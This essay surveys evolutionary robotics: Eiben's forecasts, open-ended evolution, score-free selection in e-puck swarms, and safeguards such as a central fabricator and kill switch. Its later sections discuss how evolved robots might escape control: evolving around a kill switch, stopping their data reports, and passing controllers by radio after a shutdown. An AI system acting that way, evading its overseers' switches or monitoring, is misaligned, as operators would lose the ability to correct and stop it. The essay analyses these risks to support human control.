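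*Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, University of Oslo, 2026) offers an explanation, again from simulation. The researchers evolved soft two-dimensional robots and found that inheriting learned control did worse only when the new environment both required conflicting behaviour and changed in a way the robot could not anticipate. In one test the goal switched sides every generation, so a child that walked like its parent went the wrong way. Inheritance helped again once the robots had a sensor for the direction of the goal. This is encouraging for physical robots, which can carry such sensors, but each generation in the experiment had 100 robots, five times as many as the Autonomous Robot Evolution project built in its whole experiment.

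### The forecast of 2021

In July 2021 Eiben wrote that he expected working fabricators and training facilities, integrated with a test ground, within five to ten years, or between mid-2026 and mid-2031. At the time he knew of two working fabricators, the arm that Brodbeck's team used and the one in Bristol, but no working training facility.

By late 2024 the Autonomous Robot Evolution project had a fabricator and an arena in which robots learned and were tested. It did not have mature life in Eiben's sense, in which robots work, survive and find mates. Buchanan and colleagues wrote that fabrication faults still made near-complete independence from human help infeasible. So three years into the forecast, most of the pieces existed but did not yet run as one system. Eiben's later date is still more than four years away.

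The forecast is also easier to meet than the challenge, because it covers only the facilities and not a population that evolves in them. In 2017 the VU group considered 100 births a month feasible, but the 2024 fabricator would have needed about ten weeks to make 100 robots.

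## Open-ended evolution and the power to stop it

So far, physical robot bodies have evolved for only a few generations at a time, selected by a score that researchers chose. Eiben's third challenge is to create physical robots that keep evolving with no planned end in an open environment, ideally without a score.

Eiben set this challenge mainly with biology in mind. Engineers can use any evolutionary mechanism that produces good robots, but a model of natural evolution has to resemble what it models. He accepted that robots could not reproduce the chemistry of living things, but thought that selection, reproduction and heredity would be enough in a physical medium, where, unlike in a simulator, nothing can violate the laws of physics. Biologists could then study the minimal conditions for evolution, how species emerge, what makes a population evolvable (able to produce useful new variants),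 and how fast it progresses under different conditions.

Nitschke and Eiben, in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, quote the biologist John Maynard Smith as saying that we have only one evolving system to study and cannot wait for interstellar flight to provide another. Robots could be a second such system, and experimenters could control their conditions, record everything they do and repeat the experiment. In a small precedent, John Long's team built successive generations of swimming robots to investigate how vertebrae evolved. Eiben calls the project a landmark, but building each generation by hand took days or weeks, so the team managed only a few.

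### What "open-ended" means

The 2014 article does not define open-ended evolution. In 2021 Eiben contrasted optimisation, which stops at a satisfactory solution, with real evolution, which he described as adaptation that never stops. This standard is loose, because robots whose surroundings alternated between sand and grass could meet it by switching between the same two bodies forever, without evolving any new forms.

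Researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in software and other media, have proposed stricter tests. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard (1998) measured how long each component of a population, such as a genotype, persists. Because useless components can persist by luck, the researchers compared the result with a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system in which selection is random. They called evolution unbounded if new components keep appearing that persist longer than chance would explain, and the total keeps growing. They found this pattern in the fossil record but in none of the artificial systems they examined. Tim Taylor and colleagues (2016), reporting on a workshop in York, listed several signs of open-endedness, including a continuing supply of new adaptations and continuing growth in complexity.

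To apply such a test to robots, an experimenter would have to log every birth, death and genotype, run a shadow population with randomly chosen parents, and check whether successful new bodies kept appearing as fast as before. Robots are easier to log than animals, but in a population of 20 or 40, chance would determine much of what survives, so the experimenter would have to repeat the comparison many times. A finite experiment can also show only that evolution has not stalled yet.

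### Selection without a score

Evolution can work without a fitness function if something else makes some genotypes spread more than others. Eiben distinguishes environmental selection from mate selection, which determines which survivors become parents. Environmental selection happens automatically in the real world, because robots that cannot cope there stop working, but mate selection has to be designed or done by people.

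Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents* (2012), tested a method with no score of any kind. Every robot runs the same procedure:

1. It runs on one genome, which specifies its controller, and broadcasts this genome over a short range.
2. It stores the genomes that it receives from robots nearby.
3. At the end of a fixed lifetime it deletes its own genome, picks one of the stored ones at random, mutates it and starts again.
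4. If it has received none, it stands still until one arrives.

This procedure doesn't compare robots with one another, but a genome that keeps its robot moving and out of corners reaches more robots, so it has more chances of being picked. If every robot received every genome, all genomes would have the same chance and selection would disappear.

The researchers first ran 100 simulated robots for 75 generations in an arena where they only had to meet. For the next 75 generations, each robot also used one unit of energy per step and had to collect food, which grew back more slowly when more than half the robots were active. The number of active robots fell after this change and then recovered, and the population died out in only three of 100 runs. The robots had explored little before, but now they travelled long distances, which kept them from getting stuck where the food had run out.

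Without a score, it is hard to tell whether evolution has made progress, so Bredeche and colleagues staged contests between generations. They took one genome from each of ten generations, copied each into ten robots, switched off mutation and let the genomes spread for 100 generations. Genomes from later generations tended to take over more robots than those from earlier ones.

They also ran the method on up to 20 real e-pucks, the small wheeled robots from the maze example, in an arena of 2.8 by 2.3 metres. The robots could sense the position of a "sun", an object that gave them no energy or other direct benefit. In the run they describe in detail, with 19 robots, most came to gather at the sun, probably because it was a reliable place to meet. This habit disappeared after about 400 seconds, when the number of active robots dropped to eight. It later returned, and all 19 became active. When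 a researcher moved the sun to the other side of the arena, the number of active robots fell to 14 and then recovered to 18.

These robots adapted to their surroundings without a fitness function, as Eiben wanted, but they showed little sign of open-ended evolution in the stricter sense. In the simulations, the measures of success rose and then levelled off, and Bredeche and colleagues suggest that the robots may have settled on stable but limited strategies. The environment also didn't really kill any robots, because the researchers refilled simulated robots that ran out of energy, and real robots that stood idle for five generations restarted with a random genome.

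### Adding a task

A robot that is good only at spreading its genome is of little use, so *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) added a task to the same method. The experiment simulated 100 e-puck robots in an arena with 150 green and 150 red pucks, and was run 64 times. After living for about 2,000 time steps, a robot stopped and became an "egg" for 200 steps. Passing robots gave it their genomes and a count of the pucks they had collected. The egg then favoured genomes with higher counts.

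A robot still had to reach an egg before its puck count could matter, so selection worked in two stages. At first, having offspring depended mostly on distance travelled, but after about 200,000 of the million time steps it depended more on pucks. The robots collected far more pucks than those in a control experiment with random selection and delivered genomes to eggs about as often, so the task did not reduce their ability to reproduce. Haasdijk and colleagues acknowledge that this was a favourable case, because a robot that drives around looking for pucks also meets more eggs.

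When there are two tasks, a whole population may take up only one. The researchers gave each egg a "market" that made pucks of the rarer colour worth more. This made no significant difference until they slowed down robots that collected both colours. Most populations without the market then collected almost exclusively one colour, whereas those with it collected both in roughly equal amounts. Even when a green puck was worth 100 times as much as a red one, the robots still spent considerable effort on red. But the market failed when the pressure to specialise was very strong.

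In this experiment, "environmental selection" acted only through the number of eggs each robot reached, because every robot lived for its allotted time however badly it behaved.

More importantly, in both experiments only the controllers evolved. New software replaced old in the same wheeled bodies, which is normal in this kind of research. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) reviews some 20 years of such work and describes evolution throughout as the replacement of one controller by another.

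Most physical experiments on evolving bodies still select robots by a score. Brodbeck's team selected for speed, and the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, in its 2024 results, selected for the number of floor tiles visited. In the robot baby experiment, mating did not depend on a score, but the experiment produced only one offspring. Nitschke and Eiben wrote that, as of 2022, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve. None of these systems combines evolving bodies with selection by the environment alone.

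### Four types of system

In 2021 Eiben classified evolving robot systems by what people do in them.

| | People help with selection | People do not help with selection |
|---|---|---|
| **People help with reproduction** | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| **People do not help with reproduction** | Type 3 | Type 4 |

Type 1 is robot breeding. People build the robots, choose the parents and stop when they have a good design, such as a rainforest-monitoring robot bred in a mock-up forest. In Digital Trends' *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here* (2021), Alan Winfield of the Autonomous Robot Evolution project compares its approach to the way farmers have bred animals and plants for millennia. Eiben told the interviewer Emil Rijcken that breeding farms were possible within five years, given enough money, while a hands-free system for space would take another ten or fifteen.

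That hands-free system is Type 4, and Eiben assigns never-ending adaptation to it. His example is a robot colony that prepares another planet for people. A factory there builds robots from stored parts or local materials, and the population adapts whenever conditions change.

The classification does not quite capture the third challenge, however. Type 2 could meet it in principle, since a person who assembles whatever the genotype specifies does not influence which robots reproduce. In practice, though, endless evolution would need an endless supply of assemblers. A Type 4 system also need not be open-ended. Brodbeck's robot arm came close to Type 4 in the runs where nobody helped with building, but each run selected for speed and had a planned end.

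Even Eiben's planetary colony does not rely on environmental selection alone, because he would program the robots to prefer mates that perform their tasks well. The Triangle of Life adds a test that young robots must pass before they may reproduce. Both features make sense for a useful colony, but they move it away from the model of natural evolution he described in 2014.

### The case for a central switch

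Eiben and colleagues warned in 2012 of "runaway evolution", meaning uncontrolled population growth, perhaps with new and unwanted traits. They first considered isolation, as in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. But isolation would rule out robots that have to move freely, such as companion robots or medical nano-robots, so they required a kill switch for these. They acknowledged that evolution might find a way round the switch.

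His group later based its answer on how robots reproduce. In their 2017 robot baby paper, Jelisavcic and colleagues argue that a central production centre should build every robot, and that robots should not reproduce by self-assembly or anything like eggs or pregnancy. In 2021 Eiben made this a rule for every physical system, though he would accept a few fabricators instead of one, provided that people can shut them all down. This reverses the 2012 paper's preference for distributed reproduction, since robots can still choose their mates but cannot build their own offspring.

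*Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns* (2021), which Eiben wrote with Jacintha Ellers, Gerben Meynen and Sven Nyholm, gives the fullest version of the argument. Eiben and colleagues distinguish three dangers:

- **Multiplication:** robots become so numerous that they use up space, energy or raw materials, as a plague of locusts strips a field.
- **Maladaptation:** robots become better at their task in ways that harm people, for example by cutting up car tyres for the rubber.
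- **Domination:** robots become more capable than people and begin to arrange our lives for us, perhaps kindly, as parents do for a child.

The first two do not require human-level intelligence. Large numbers of simple robots that cooperate, as ants do, could be enough.

A central facility helps most against multiplication, because its operators can limit how many robots it makes each day. They can also test new robots before releasing them. Eiben and colleagues also suggest predicting where evolution is heading and building safe goals into the robots. They acknowledge that accurate prediction is not yet possible, and that mutation could alter the goals, so operators would have to check every new generation.

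### One fabricator and a limited stock of parts

This kind of control might prevent a colony from evolving in an open-ended way. The following reasoning uses Eiben's design but is not his. Suppose a colony has one fabricator and 100 electronic "brains", which the fabricator cannot make itself. The colony can then never have more than 100 working robots, which is good for safety. If the fabricator does not recycle the brains, evolution ends after 100 births. If it does, and 90% of the brains survive each robot's life, the colony can have 100 + 90 + 81 and so on, or 1,000 births in total. At the ten robots a week that Buchanan's team expected, the brains would then last about two years.

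A finite amount of material does not by itself rule out open-ended evolution, since life on Earth has also had to reuse its materials. With perfect recycling and a lasting power supply, births could continue indefinitely. Nitschke and Eiben describe a factory that takes apart each generation of robots and reuses the components. However, it scores robots on their task, and its design allows evolution to stop once they are perfectly adapted.

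The fixed list of components is a more serious limit. The fabricator can print skeletons in endless shapes, but it cannot make a new kind of sensor or motor. It also does not evolve, whereas in nature the machinery of reproduction evolves too. A colony like this might produce new bodies for a very long time, but they would all be arrangements of the same components.

Eiben's alternative is a factory that makes its parts from local soil and gases. This would loosen the limit but also weaken a safeguard. He and his co-authors suggest preventing robots from reproducing elsewhere by making them depend on an essential ingredient whose supply people control. The more a colony can make for itself, the less protection this provides.

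Eiben told Rijcken that shutting down the fabricator might not stop existing robots at once, but they would have no more offspring. A robot that had learned to cut up tyres could therefore continue until it broke down or ran out of power, and one that could recharge itself might continue for years.

Shutting down the reproduction centre might not stop all evolution either. Nitschke and Eiben write that it effectively would, which is true of bodies, but the e-pucks of 2012 evolved new controllers by radio, without a fabricator. If robots in the colony could exchange controllers the same way, their behaviour would keep evolving after the shutdown. A complete switch would also have to block these exchanges, and preferably be able to turn off each robot.

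### Objections and replies

One objection is that these dangers are far-fetched, and in 2024 the fabricator still needed somebody to watch it. Eiben and colleagues reply that if people wait until the dangers appear to think about them, it will probably be too late. Their rule also restricts little at present, because nobody can yet build robots that lay eggs.

Another risk is that robots might escape control anyway. Eiben and colleagues consider it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the facility. They think robots are more likely to stop reporting their data, and propose a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box. They also worry that the people in charge may grow fond of robots with big eyes or appealing sounds and hesitate to use the switch. This danger seems greatest in a breeding farm, where people choose the parents and an appealing robot could have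 more offspring for that reason alone.

The switch also faces a moral objection. Eiben and colleagues ask whether, if evolved robots count as a form of life, ending their evolution is more like turning off a machine or killing a living being. They leave the question open, but note that such doubts could limit human control. A partial reply, not made in the paper, is that closing the fabricator destroys no robots, and operators who keep the genotypes can restart evolution later.

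It is less clear who would be responsible for harm done by an evolved robot, since nobody designed it. Eiben and colleagues adopt a standard that requires the system to serve human interests and at least one person to understand how it works and its moral implications. They think monitoring and a central facility do much to meet the first requirement, but admit that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second.

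Eiben recommends Type 4 systems for places that people cannot easily reach or supervise, but his safety switch works only if somebody is watching and can act in time. In a planetary colony, the operators would depend on a radio link to learn that something had gone wrong and to shut the factory down. An automatic limit on births would help control the population, but it would not detect a dangerous new behaviour.
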